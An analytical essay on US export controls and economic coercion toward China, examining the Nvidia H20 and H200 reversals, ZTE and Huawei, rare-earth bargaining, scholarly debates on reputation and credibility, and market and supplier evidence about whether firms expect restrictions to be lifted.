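### Threats that never have to be carried out

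The political scientist Daniel Drezner gave a reason to think that economic threats work better than they appear to. If a target would rather concede than suffer sanctions, and believes they are coming, it should concede before they start. The sanctions that governments impose therefore fall mostly on targets that were always going to resist. Anyone who studies only those cases will underestimate how well threats work.

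Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, noted that only five of the 116 cases in the leading database of the time had ended with a threat. He instead studied disputes in which US law made threats public and easy to count. He treated a threat as successful only if the target made significant concessions, such as changing its laws and enforcing the changes.

| Subject of dispute | Cases | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
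|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

In 69 percent of the cases, the United States never imposed the sanctions. The figures fit Drezner's argument, although they can't rule out that the United States made easier demands in the cases that ended early.

ZTE, Huawei and the H20 are a biased sample of US threats, because the government carried out each one. A company that gave up an Iranian contract after reading about ZTE would leave no public record. Export controls may therefore deter more than these cases suggest, but nobody can say how much more.

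Drezner's argument supports relief only indirectly, since a target will concede early only if it expects the government to spare it. The environmental cases come closer to supporting relief after a restriction has begun, because some targets conceded within days of the sanctions, apparently once they realised the United States was not bluffing.

Drezner also limited economic coercion to threats that carry a stated demand. In the EconoFact interview *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), he gave the example of American pressure on Israel to attend the 1991 Madrid peace conference, which Israel attended. He contrasted this with CoCom, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet Union, which made no real demand. Such an embargo is meant to deny the target technology, so the target can do nothing to get it lifted. The H20 ban looked like an embargo in April 2025, but by July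 officials were describing it as coercion.

### Why officials let the chips go

Nvidia mainly argued that restrictions would drive customers to its Chinese rivals. Fortune (2025) reported its warning that the restrictions could push other countries towards China's AI technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted AI developers everywhere to build on the American "technology stack", the chips and the software that runs on them.

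Officials adopted much of this reasoning. On 15 July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He called the H20 roughly Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China could build.

The administration also wanted to deny Huawei its home market. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said that American companies should take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Huawei already had a chip as good as the H20, in which case a ban would only hurt Nvidia and encourage buyers to look elsewhere. Three days later, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025),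 disputed this in a letter to Lutnick, writing that the H20 was significantly better than anything Huawei could make.

In January 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave a similar reason for the H200 rule, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that such sales served national security by keeping China dependent.

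If the dependence argument is right, selling chips now strengthens later threats because it raises L, the buyer's loss from a cut-off. Huawei's experience supports part of the argument, since the company put enormous effort into replacing what it could no longer buy. But Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the H20 decision, gives two good reasons to doubt that renewed sales would reverse such efforts. Chinese companies would keep supporting domestic chips in case of another crackdown, and Beijing would have another reason to improve those chips if Washington relaxed its controls whenever they got better.

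Lutnick's "addicted" remark added to China's efforts to move away from foreign chips, according to OODAloop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

### Lutnick's account and Bessent's

The third reason was that American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need rare-earth magnets, which China had largely stopped exporting. Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether they had traded chips for the magnets.

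When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it cited the risk of use in Chinese supercomputers. Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025) reports that Bessent told a Senate subcommittee on 11 June that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". He pointed to the H20 ban as proof that the administration was tightening controls. Two days earlier, a senior official had said that the United States was willing to ease controls on certain chips in exchange for rare earths.

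Five weeks later Lutnick described exactly that on CNBC. According to Wccftech's transcript, he said the government had "held it up", meaning the sale of the chips, and then, in the magnets deal with China, "we told them that we would start to resell them".

Bessent changed his account the same day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). He called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". When asked again whether there had been a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic".

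Bessent's two statements are hard to reconcile because the London talks had ended by the time he testified in June. He may have meant that no formal agreement exchanged one item for the other. Rhodium Group found no official calling the ban a bargaining chip before July, so it may also have begun as a security measure and become useful in the talks later. China's negotiators may have understood the offer, but other governments and companies had heard a cabinet member deny that it existed, so they could hardly learn from it that concessions bring relief.

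### When relief supports a threat

Relief should strengthen later threats when the government stated its demand beforehand, the target met it, and the relief lasted. Without a stated demand, observers can't tell what the target did to get relief. If the target did not meet the demand, observers learn that a company can wait out a restriction or get someone else to remove it. If the relief does not last, they learn that conceding gains a target very little. *Between Power and Promise* (Reddie and Walker 2025) makes this last point about the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran.

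| | Demand stated beforehand? | Target met it? | Relief lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Yes, though the terms for ending the ban came only in June 2018 | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Huawei | No | It had no demand to meet | No, the government revoked some licences |
| H20 | Not publicly | China's government eased magnet exports; Chinese chip buyers conceded nothing | Yes, so far, though few sales followed |

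The ZTE case comes closest to fitting this view. ZTE knew what would trigger a ban, had to pay before BIS lifted the ban, and has kept its relief for more than eight years. The main flaw is that Trump announced early on that he wanted ZTE back in business, which made the relief look less conditional than it was.

Companies already under a ban learned from the settlement that concessions can get it lifted, but those considering a violation learned that a ban may not last. ZTE has stayed in contact with US authorities over the bribery investigation, perhaps because it trusts that it could settle again, or perhaps simply because it fears another ban.

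Huawei fails on every count. A company in its position would learn to buy as much as possible while the licences lasted.

The meaning of the H20 case depends on whom the United States was trying to influence. If the targets were the Chinese companies suspected of putting the chips in supercomputers, those companies got relief without changing anything. The government expected payment from Nvidia, their American supplier, which gave the buyers no reason to think that obeying would have helped them. In the formula, p fell for the buyers and c did not change.

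If the target was the Chinese government, the case for relief is stronger, because China did speed up its approvals of rare-earth exports. But when Washington told Nvidia in April that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future", it did not mention magnets. The relief has held in law, and Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). However, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule within two months of granting the first H20 licences. China could reasonably have seen that as new pressure of the kind a government with a reputation for restraint would avoid.

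The United States handled another set of controls better in the same talks. When China's magnet deliveries lagged, it restricted chip design software and aircraft parts. Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick said in June the United States would lift these countermeasures only once rare earths were flowing, and China's Commerce Ministry publicly described a similar exchange. Washington stated its condition before it gave relief, and the condition required action that Beijing itself could take.

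### The risk of counter-leverage

The main objection is that trading relief for concessions encourages other governments to acquire leverage. If withholding magnets gets chip controls lifted, Beijing has a reason to withhold magnets again, or to find other goods that American industry cannot do without. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote that China had "finally succeeded" in making American security controls negotiable after trying for more than 40 years.

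Defenders reply that China already had this leverage and was using it. Beijing added seven rare earths to its export control list in early April 2025, in response to American tariffs and shortly before the H20 letter. CNN reported that Lutnick said the United States imposed its countermeasures because China was "slow-rolling" the magnets. On this account, Washington needed something to trade to get factories running again, and refusing to bargain would not have removed China's leverage.

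In Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test for Future Export Deals* (2025), Bessent also denied putting a price on national security, saying he saw no security issue with the H20. That answers the charge that he sold something dangerous, but it contradicts the reason the government gave for the ban in April. If officials can call a ban a security measure when they impose it and say three months later that lifting it is harmless, China has good reason to treat the next security control as negotiable.

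The H20 reversal can't have caused restrictions that China had already imposed, so the timing supports the defenders on that point. But the reversal could still have encouraged China to use them again. By November 2026, fear of Chinese retaliation had become an argument inside the US government against new controls. Caputo and Curi reported that Lutnick warned Trump in the Oval Office that acting against suspected chip diversion "will start a trade war with China". His colleagues answered that China was already doing what he feared, and Trump sided with them. Trump had now approved such action three times that year, and by Caputo and Curi's account Commerce had yet to carry it out.

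## The view that targets judge present interests, not past reversals

The arguments for and against relief both assume that a target studies how the United States treated earlier targets. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press studied several major crises of the last century and found little sign that governments did this. They concluded that a threatened government judges a threat by whether its opponent currently has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. If they are right, a Chinese company facing a new American control would focus on the current trade talks and give little weight to what happened with ZTE or the H20.

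### Bluffs that did no harm

Mercer's *Reputation and international politics* examines two crises over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina before the First World War. It compares deterrence theory, which predicts that a government looks weak after backing down, with a theory from social psychology that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. On the psychological theory, an opponent can earn a reputation for resolve but not for weakness, because leaders attribute its firmness to character but its backing down to the situation, and so do not count on it backing down again.

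Allies should react differently, because they don't want Washington to give way. China might attribute the H20 reversal to the shortage of magnets, while an ally that Washington had pressed to tighten its own chip controls might attribute it to American unreliability.

Mercer also studied the Korean War. In an article quoted in Appel's (2013) *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, he wrote that US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake. The French instead feared that American resolve would start a major war over territory of little strategic value, according to a further extract in The American Conservative's *The Cult of “Credibility”*.

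*The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) examines how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s, when both countries repeatedly gave way to Hitler. German leaders believed the threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany. Press wrote that they "almost never discussed past British and French irresolution" when debating what to do (quoted in the HKS Student Policy Review). Giving way was still a mistake on this account, because it made Germany stronger. By the same logic, the danger in selling China the H200 would be the computing power it provides, not the impression the sale makes.

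The Soviet record is even harder to explain if credibility depends on reputation. Press's *What causes credibility?* uses American and British archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. Moscow repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet its credibility with American and British officials grew, as Press's theory predicted from the balance of power and interests. The same officials nonetheless worried constantly about their own reputation.

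Press could read records of what officials said to each other in private. No comparable record of Chinese deliberations over ZTE or the H20 is public, so nobody can apply his test directly to the chip cases.

### Later evidence that the record matters

In 2015 the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that Mercer and Press were wrong to look for evidence of reputation in what leaders say during a crisis. In their view, leaders in a crisis discuss the newest information. They have little reason to mention earlier disputes, because those disputes have already shaped their view of what the opponent cares about.

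Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows how past reversals can shape a judgement of present interests. Before the invasion, Foreign Minister Costa Méndez saw a pattern of British retreat running from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia, and concluded that Britain would not use force. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. That judgement was wrong, and it was based partly on Britain's earlier retreats.

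Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked at military disputes between 1816 and 2001, comparing countries that had yielded without fighting in the previous year with countries that had not yielded for a decade.

| Situation | Chance of a new challenge after yielding |
|---|---|
| Any dispute, any challenger | More than doubled |
| Challenger had no part in the earlier dispute | About 60% higher |
| Both disputes concerned territory | More than 15 times as high |
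| Earlier dispute was about something else, new one about territory | No statistically clear effect |

The effect was about as strong after the leader who yielded had left office. *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, points to similar findings elsewhere, including that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, another political scientist, objected in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that these figures measure who won and lost, not perceptions of resolve. Countries that are good at winning disputes may face fewer of them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for national power, which weakens that explanation, but they had no direct evidence of what challengers believed.

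Pfundstein Chamberlain studied the threats the United States made to force other states to change their behaviour in international crises between 1945 and 2007, and found that it carried out every one. Most of the threats made after the Cold War failed anyway. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and still refused to concede. Her explanation is that weaker states believe the United States will start a war but doubt that it will accept the losses of a long one.

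This distinction applies to export controls. After ZTE, Huawei and the H20, no Chinese company could reasonably doubt that Washington will impose restrictions, but the reversals raise doubts about how long it will tolerate lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

Most scholars in this field now accept that reputations exist. They disagree more about how far a lesson from one dispute applies to the next, and the figures on territory suggest that it applies best to disputes of the same kind.

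### When enforcement hurts the sender's own firms

If present interests matter most, a target needs some way to estimate them. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2014) presents a game-theoretic model in which much depends on market share. When a government bans its firms from trading with a target country, foreign competitors can take their customers. Strict enforcement could leave the firms less competitive, so the government often has a reason to enforce its own ban leniently, and a target that understands this has less to fear from the ban.

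In the model, sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market. A much cruder calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the target's loss from a full cut-off is 10 times the share of its market that the sender's firms supply, and the chance of enforcement falls by one percentage point for each percentage point of market share.

| Market share of sender's firms | Target's loss if enforced | Chance of enforcement | Expected loss |
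|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

If the share is small, the government can tolerate the losses from enforcing the ban, but the target barely suffers. The ban would hurt the target badly if the share were very large, but the government would then have too much to lose by enforcing it.

The model also implies that governments tend to impose sanctions only when the conditions for success are poor. This may be because, as Drezner argues, targets concede at the threat stage when conditions are good. Bapat and Kwon tested the model's implications on a database of both threatened and imposed sanctions.

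ZTE fits the idea of a moderate share quite well. American firms supplied 25 to 30 percent of its components, and the cut-off made it negotiate within weeks. But Huawei spent only about 16 percent of its component budget with American firms in 2018, and the later chip rules still halved sales at its consumer business. American sellers' market share is therefore a poor measure of how much harm Washington could do, because the rules also reached foreign factories that used American machines, and a single part that no one else makes can matter more than a quarter of the budget.

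The model explains the pressure on Washington over Nvidia better than it explains Washington's response. In the model, the government goes easy on firms that break its ban. Nvidia, however, stopped shipping the H20 at once, and the government then openly licensed the sales and asked for a share of the proceeds.

Market share might also help explain why controls tightened again in November 2026. The sales at stake had fallen from about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue to around 2 percent, so a new restriction on Chinese firms risked less American money. This explanation is incomplete because the November rule also made it harder to sell chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

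Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested predictions that most bargaining models of sanctions share, for example that threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little and when the sender cares more about the issue. They found no support for these predictions. This is a problem for extending Mercer and Press's argument to sanctions, since a target that judges present interests should consider both factors. Morgan and Kobayashi concluded that researchers should pay more attention to how governments enforce sanctions law and how businesses adjust to it, which is close to what Bapat and Kwon had started to do.

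### Foundational and transactional controls

A government's interest in keeping a control depends on its purpose. In its July 2025 analysis of the H20 decision, Rhodium Group distinguished between foundational controls, meant to contain China's chip and AI development, and transactional controls, meant for bargaining. The main foundational controls restrict the machines Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. The clearest transactional control was the brief 2025 restriction on chip design software.

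A target that makes this distinction can expect Washington to trade away a transactional control and still believe that a foundational one will last. On this view, selling China the H20 should not make the controls on chipmaking machines less credible. A new president, a new round of trade talks or a change in market share should change a target's expectations more than another reversal would.

Rhodium Group expected the controls on chipmaking machines to survive the H20 decision, partly because Nvidia had no reason to oppose them. If Chinese factories could buy better machines, Huawei could make more chips to compete with Nvidia's. The prediction has held up reasonably well so far, since the January 2026 rule eased sales of finished chips but not of the machines that make them.

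The Affiliates Rule, which covered subsidiaries of listed firms, is a problem for the distinction. While BIS was drafting it, Rhodium Group listed it among the measures that fitted a policy of containing China. But the government suspended the rule soon after issuing it, apparently as part of a trade deal. Evidently, a control designed for containment can become a bargaining chip if the other side offers enough.

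Targets also can't always tell whether a control is meant for bargaining or for security. The H20 letter arrived on the day the United States raised tariffs on China to 125 percent, which suggested bargaining, but officials justified it on security grounds. Three months later BIS had still not published a rule to follow the letter, which might have been a clue that the control wouldn't last. But the Affiliates Rule didn't last either, even though BIS published it.

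### Interests, presidents and the November 2026 rule

The change of president made less difference to Huawei than this view implies. BIS's figures show that it approved most licence applications and denied only two in the months around the handover from Trump to Biden. Biden's officials revoked licences in 2024, but Huawei's recovery had by then given them a new reason to act.

Trade talks are a better guide to when the US will ease its controls. They were under way when the government gave relief to ZTE, released the H20 and suspended the Affiliates Rule. But they would have been a poor guide in November 2026, when BIS tightened the rules on remote access to chips while Trump was expecting to meet Xi. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing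 power to Chinese companies. Someone who expected a third reversal after those on the H20 and H200 would also have been wrong.

China's response suggests that it took the new rule seriously, though a public protest is weak evidence of private belief. The Foreign Ministry would probably have objected whether or not it expected the rule to last. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the rule ran counter to "the common understandings reached by the two sides" and promised "necessary steps" in reply. Beijing appears to think its earlier bargains should have ruled out such a control.

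The November rule is also easier to explain by present interests than it was to predict from them. The Treasury wanted to stop chips leaking to China, but an outsider could hardly have known that it would win the argument against those who wanted calm relations with Beijing. The more the theory depends on such details, the more a target has to rely on how Washington settled similar arguments before.

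### What a reversal under pressure reveals

Perhaps any American government would have allowed H20 exports again once car and weapons factories were running short of magnets. If so, the reversal is almost no evidence of whether this government is unusually weak, as in the earlier updating example when both kinds of government reverse equally often. Targets may still learn from it how much pressure is enough to force a reversal.

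Suppose China knows that Washington will lift a control at some level of economic pain between 0 and 100, but has no idea which level. It would give pressure of 20 a 20 percent chance of working. If Washington then gives way at 40, China learns that the breaking point is 40 or lower, without changing its view of American character. Pressure of 20 now has a 50 percent chance of working, and pressure of 40 should work every time, as long as American interests stay the same.

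Rhodium Group similarly concluded from the H20 decision that Beijing now knew technology controls were negotiable, though Biden's officials had long said they were not. It suspected that merger approvals had worked as leverage too, because China's competition regulator cleared one American software company, Synopsys, to buy another, Ansys, the day before the H20 announcement.

The amount of pressure needed to make the United States back down can also change. If American manufacturers found another source of magnets, the pressure that worked in 2025 might no longer be enough, and China would be relying on an outdated estimate.

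## Do firms and investors expect threats to be withdrawn?

Every view of reversals includes a claim about what companies expect after a threat. Outsiders cannot observe these expectations and have to infer them from what companies and investors do with their money, but an expected reversal is rarely the only possible explanation for those decisions.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain it |
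|---|---|---|
| Share prices | How much investors expect a restriction to cost | A small fall may mean they expect relief, or that the company has little at stake |
| Company forecasts | Which sales managers are willing to count on | Caution, since missing a forecast is embarrassing and beating one is not |
| Investment and supplier decisions | Whether companies keep open the chance of future sales | Existing contracts, or a lack of other customers |
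| Compliance | Whether companies fear punishment | Other laws that require the same checks |

### What a share price can reveal

Suppose a lasting restriction would cut an American supplier's value by 10 percent. If investors see a 50 percent chance that the government will soon lift it at no cost to the supplier, the shares should fall by 5 percent on the announcement. They should also fall by 5 percent if investors are sure the restriction will last but think it will do only half as much damage. Share prices can't show which of these beliefs investors held, because in both cases the shares fall by the same amount and regain it if the government relents. A recovery does show that investors were not already certain of relief, since otherwise the shares would not have fallen.

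Several studies have found that American suppliers lose value when the US government restricts their Chinese customers. *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?* (Allen 2021) compared suppliers' returns with those expected from the wider market's performance. *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, Bai and Li's study of Huawei's suppliers, put the shortfall at 2.2 percent. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster, reports a fall of 2.9 percent from ten days before an Entity List announcement to ten days after. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the loss at 2.5 percent over twenty days, or $130 billion for all the affected suppliers. These studies probably cover many of the same announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

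The $130 billion loss is hard to explain if investors believed that most controls would soon be withdrawn. Huawei spent about $11 billion with American firms in the year before it was added to the Entity List, and losing a customer of that size for a few months would cost suppliers far less than $130 billion. Investors evidently expected many of the controls to last, or feared that more would follow.

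The poster also found that shares in the listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.5 percent. Investors presumably expected the listed companies to buy more in China, and Liberty Street Economics found that they tried to. Buying the suppliers' shares would make little sense if American sellers were likely to return within weeks, but it could still be profitable if the reversal came later, because a customer that has lost its supplier once may prefer to keep the new one.

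Professional investors do not seem to have avoided the damage. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers performed worse and had more volatile returns.

### The 2020 WeChat ban

On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on American dealings with the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, starting in 45 days. Investors had heard rumours about TikTok, but the order against WeChat, which belongs to Tencent, was a surprise. *Financial Sanction Spillovers and Firm Interdependence* (Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman, 2025) uses the WeChat order to study how a threat to one company affects others. It predicts each company's returns from those of large American companies and measures how far actual returns fell short.

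| Shares traded in the United States | Companies selected | Shortfall on 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1 | 8.4 points |
| Companies that relied on WeChat for revenue | 38 | 3.3 points |
| Companies in which Tencent held shares | 29 | 2.7 points |
| Chinese companies | 208 | 2.0 points |

Within a week the shortfall had grown to 6.6 points for the companies that relied on WeChat and 4.4 points for those that Tencent partly owned. The two groups overlap, and the averages leave out companies whose returns the model predicted poorly. Investors took the order seriously, although by then they had seen Washington rescue ZTE and repeatedly extend Huawei's temporary licence.

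It is less clear how long the fear lasted. In an appendix, Crippa and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler model that compares each company with the S&P 500. In this model, Chinese companies fell 2.7 points short on 7 August, made up most of that by 13 August, and slipped again the next day. The simpler model may be less reliable because it covers only 44 Chinese companies, but its results leave open the possibility that investors soon decided they had overreacted.

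In the appendix, Crippa and colleagues also follow Tencent for a year, by the end of which its total shortfall exceeded 100 points. The total can be that large only because the method adds up daily differences. They caution that much else happened to Tencent that year, including a Chinese antitrust investigation. A US court blocked the WeChat ban before it took effect, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021. If Tencent's shares had been down mainly because investors feared the ban, they should then have recovered.

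Investors may have expected TikTok to be sold rather than banned. *Who Benefits from a TikTok Ban?* examines how American social media shares moved between 2019 and 2025 as a ban became more or less likely. Large companies' shares gained from the prospect of a ban, but small companies' shares did not. The study attributes this to investors expecting that TikTok's owner would have to sell its American business at a low price, and that only a large company could afford it. But large platforms might also have picked up most of TikTok's users and advertisers after a ban, so the share movements are weak evidence that investors expected a sale.

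### Nvidia's shares and forecasts

One-day moves in the share prices of Nvidia and AMD are hard to interpret as evidence of what investors believed about the chip reversals, because the shares respond to so much other news. The H20 letter, for example, coincided with a large increase in US tariffs on China. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia revealed that it had stopped shipping to China, but it also reported that quarterly revenue had doubled in a year and that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

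Comparing Nvidia's shares with AMD's would help filter out general news about AI chips, but it would also filter out part of the effect of the reversals, because the 15 percent deal and the January 2026 rule covered AMD too.

Nvidia's forecasts are easier to interpret. In November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the previous quarter. It forecast $130 billion for the next one, plus or minus 3 percent, and assumed no revenue from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia had stopped shipping by then, so the assumption followed from its own decision.

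The August forecast is more revealing because Nvidia held licences at the time and still left China out. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the forecast quarter. Either the sales surprised Nvidia or, more likely, it had left out revenue it thought possible but did not want to promise. The omission made little difference to the forecast, since the sales were smaller than the $3.9 billion margin of error Nvidia put on its next one.

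Nvidia may have assumed zero sales under the licences because Washington might revoke them, Beijing might block the imports, or customers might not order. If the forecast reflects any view of Washington, it suggests Nvidia did not trust the easing of controls to last.

Nvidia also does not appear to have held back purchases until Chinese sales returned. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter for which it reported the halt, though the total does not show whether it set any of that capacity aside for China.

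### Who stayed with Huawei

Bai and Li studied what American companies did after the government restricted Huawei but continued to license some sales. Their data cover 545 US companies from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 39 supplied Huawei and 506 were competitors that never did. Bai and Li treated 2020 as the start of the real restriction, because the temporary licence ended and the rules on foreign-made chips took effect that year.

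Bai and Li sorted Huawei's suppliers into three groups. Those that stayed had supplied Huawei before 2018 and continued throughout 2020 to 2023. Those that left had also supplied it before 2018 but stopped during that period, and the entrants began supplying it for the first time. Bai and Li then compared each group's return on assets (operating profit before depreciation, as a share of total assets) with that of similar competitors.

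| Group | Companies | Return on assets compared with competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 15 | 1.2 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Left | 14 | 0.5 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Entered | 10 | 4.5 points higher, statistically significant |
| All suppliers | 39 | No difference |

The entrants' advantage was about $2 per $100 of assets in the first year, too small to be statistically clear, then $5 in the second year and $6 in the fourth. This was large, since the average company in the sample earned about $6 per $100 of assets. The advantage doesn't show up at all in the average for all suppliers.

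Bai and Li explain these choices with real options theory, which applies the logic of a financial option to business decisions. When a decision is costly to undo and conditions may change, waiting has value. For example, a supplier with a production line for Huawei can close it now or keep it idle for a year at a cost of 2. If BIS then eases its rules, the line earns 10, and if not, the supplier closes it. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of easing is above 20 percent, so a supplier that thinks the restriction is 75 percent likely to stay would still wait.

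Other customers make waiting less attractive. If another buyer would pay 3 for the line's capacity today but not in a year, the supplier should wait only if the chance of easing is above 50 percent. Consistent with this, Bai and Li found that suppliers with more customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to leave. Having 2.7 times as many such customers raised the chance by about 21 percentage points, though the estimate is based on only 30 companies.

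A company that has never supplied Huawei must instead decide whether to start. It would have to spend money that it may lose if BIS tightens the rules, so it should wait unless the expected profit comfortably exceeds the cost. It also needs enough financial room to survive a bad outcome, and companies with less debt were indeed more likely to enter.

These results suggest that suppliers thought the rules might change, but they don't show that suppliers expected a reversal. In the example, waiting makes sense even when easing is unlikely. The theory also assumes that companies can't tell whether restrictions will tighten or ease, and fear of tightening discourages entry just as hope of easing discourages exit. Some suppliers may not have needed any change, because they sold items that required no licence or already held a licence, but Bai and Li could not see individual licences.

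The timing of the exits is just as ambiguous. Three of the 14 companies left in 2021, five in 2022 and six in 2023. Most stayed for at least two years after the rules tightened. They may have hoped for relief, but some may have been using licences they already had, which normally last four years. The study also left out suppliers that quit in 2020, for lack of data, so the typical supplier appears to have stayed longer than it did.

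Public comments on Huawei's temporary licence also hint that companies did not expect the US to end the listing. None of the 52 suppliers that Bai and Li originally identified commented in its own name, but industry associations represented four of them. Commenters asked for longer extensions and clearer licensing, not an end to the listing. Companies that thought removal was a real possibility might have asked for it, though they may have preferred to do so in private.

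Lobbying spending did not predict which companies left or which entered. If well-connected companies had stayed because they expected to win licences, companies that spent more on lobbying would probably have been less likely to leave. The finding is only weak evidence against the idea that companies were relying on political access, because total lobbying spending is a crude measure of influence over one BIS decision.

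The entrants' profits are even weaker evidence of expectations. They come from ten companies, nine of which entered in 2020, when a chip boom was beginning. Bai and Li tried to allow for this by comparing the entrants with competitors in the same markets, but they acknowledge that other shocks could have affected the two groups differently. They also think companies entered only if they saw an unusually good opportunity, so another company could not expect the same profits. And profits made by 2023 don't show how likely the companies thought success was when they entered.

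### Tariff threats as a comparison

Trump's tariff threats are a looser comparison, but there are many more of them. South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats* reports a count by Bloomberg Economics of 49 threats and new trade investigations between the November 2024 election and January 2026. Trump had carried out about a quarter of them and had withdrawn or not yet imposed another 43 percent. That 43 percent does not show how often he backs down, because it includes recent threats that he had had little time to act on.

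Investors call the pattern "Taco", short for "Trump always chickens out", a term that the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong coined. By January 2026 investors were mostly ignoring new tariff threats, including ones against Canada and South Korea. Of all the evidence, this is the clearest sign that they expected threats not to be carried out.

Investors had been less relaxed in April 2025. *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations*, an International Monetary Fund study by Beyer, Tong and Zhou (2026), found that shares fell most after the tariff announcement of 2 April at companies that depended on US trade or were especially sensitive to uncertainty. The same companies recovered most after Trump paused the tariffs and reached trade deals, which shows that investors had not been sure he would retreat. Dependence on US trade and sensitivity to uncertainty explained only about a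 fifth of the fall among companies in internationally traded industries, and about a tenth of the rebound.

Calm markets might also make it easier for Trump to follow through. If falling share prices push the White House to retreat, investors who hold their shares because they expect a retreat remove some of that pressure. Trump could then carry out a larger share of his threats just as investors become confident that the share will stay low.

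Investors who base their expectations on past tariff threats could easily misjudge export controls. Tariff threats are usually public, so the two sides can bargain before the tariff starts. The ZTE ban and the H20 letter took effect at once, so the uncertainty was over how long they would last, and counting unfulfilled threats is little help in predicting that. A control on a few products is also less likely than a worldwide tariff to cause a market fall that might make a president reconsider.

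### Does punishing one company deter others?

If companies expected the government to let violators off, they would have less reason to change their behaviour when it punished others. Most research on this concerns the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions and often fines companies for breaking them.

*Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) found that US trade with sanctioned states between 2003 and 2015 was lower after OFAC penalised violators. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (Early and Peterson, 2024) found that trade between sanctioned states and third countries also fell after such penalties, even when the punished company had no connection to either country. The findings suggest that companies notice when others are penalised. But OFAC may also penalise more companies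 when Washington is tightening sanctions generally, and the tightening alone could reduce trade.

OFAC seems to make examples of companies whose punishment will attract publicity. Preble and Early, in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations*, studied its enforcement actions against 207 companies from 2010 to 2021. The most prominent American companies paid fines about five times as large as the least prominent did. Among foreign companies, the ratio was more than 18 to one. Preble and Early argue that managers remember a large fine on a famous company and overestimate their own chance of receiving one. But they did not interview officials about their motives, and prominent companies may also commit larger violations.

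If this account of memory is right, ZTE's shutdown might frighten other companies more than its eventual cost would justify. But the rescue was about as prominent as the ban, so managers might remember both.

Investors seem to punish violators only when paying attention. *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley, 2026) covers 74 OFAC penalties on publicly traded financial companies. When Americans had recently been searching for OFAC online, companies with larger penalties lost several times the fine in market value, reaching 6.2 times between nine trading days before the announcement and nine days after. When few people were searching, there was no such loss.

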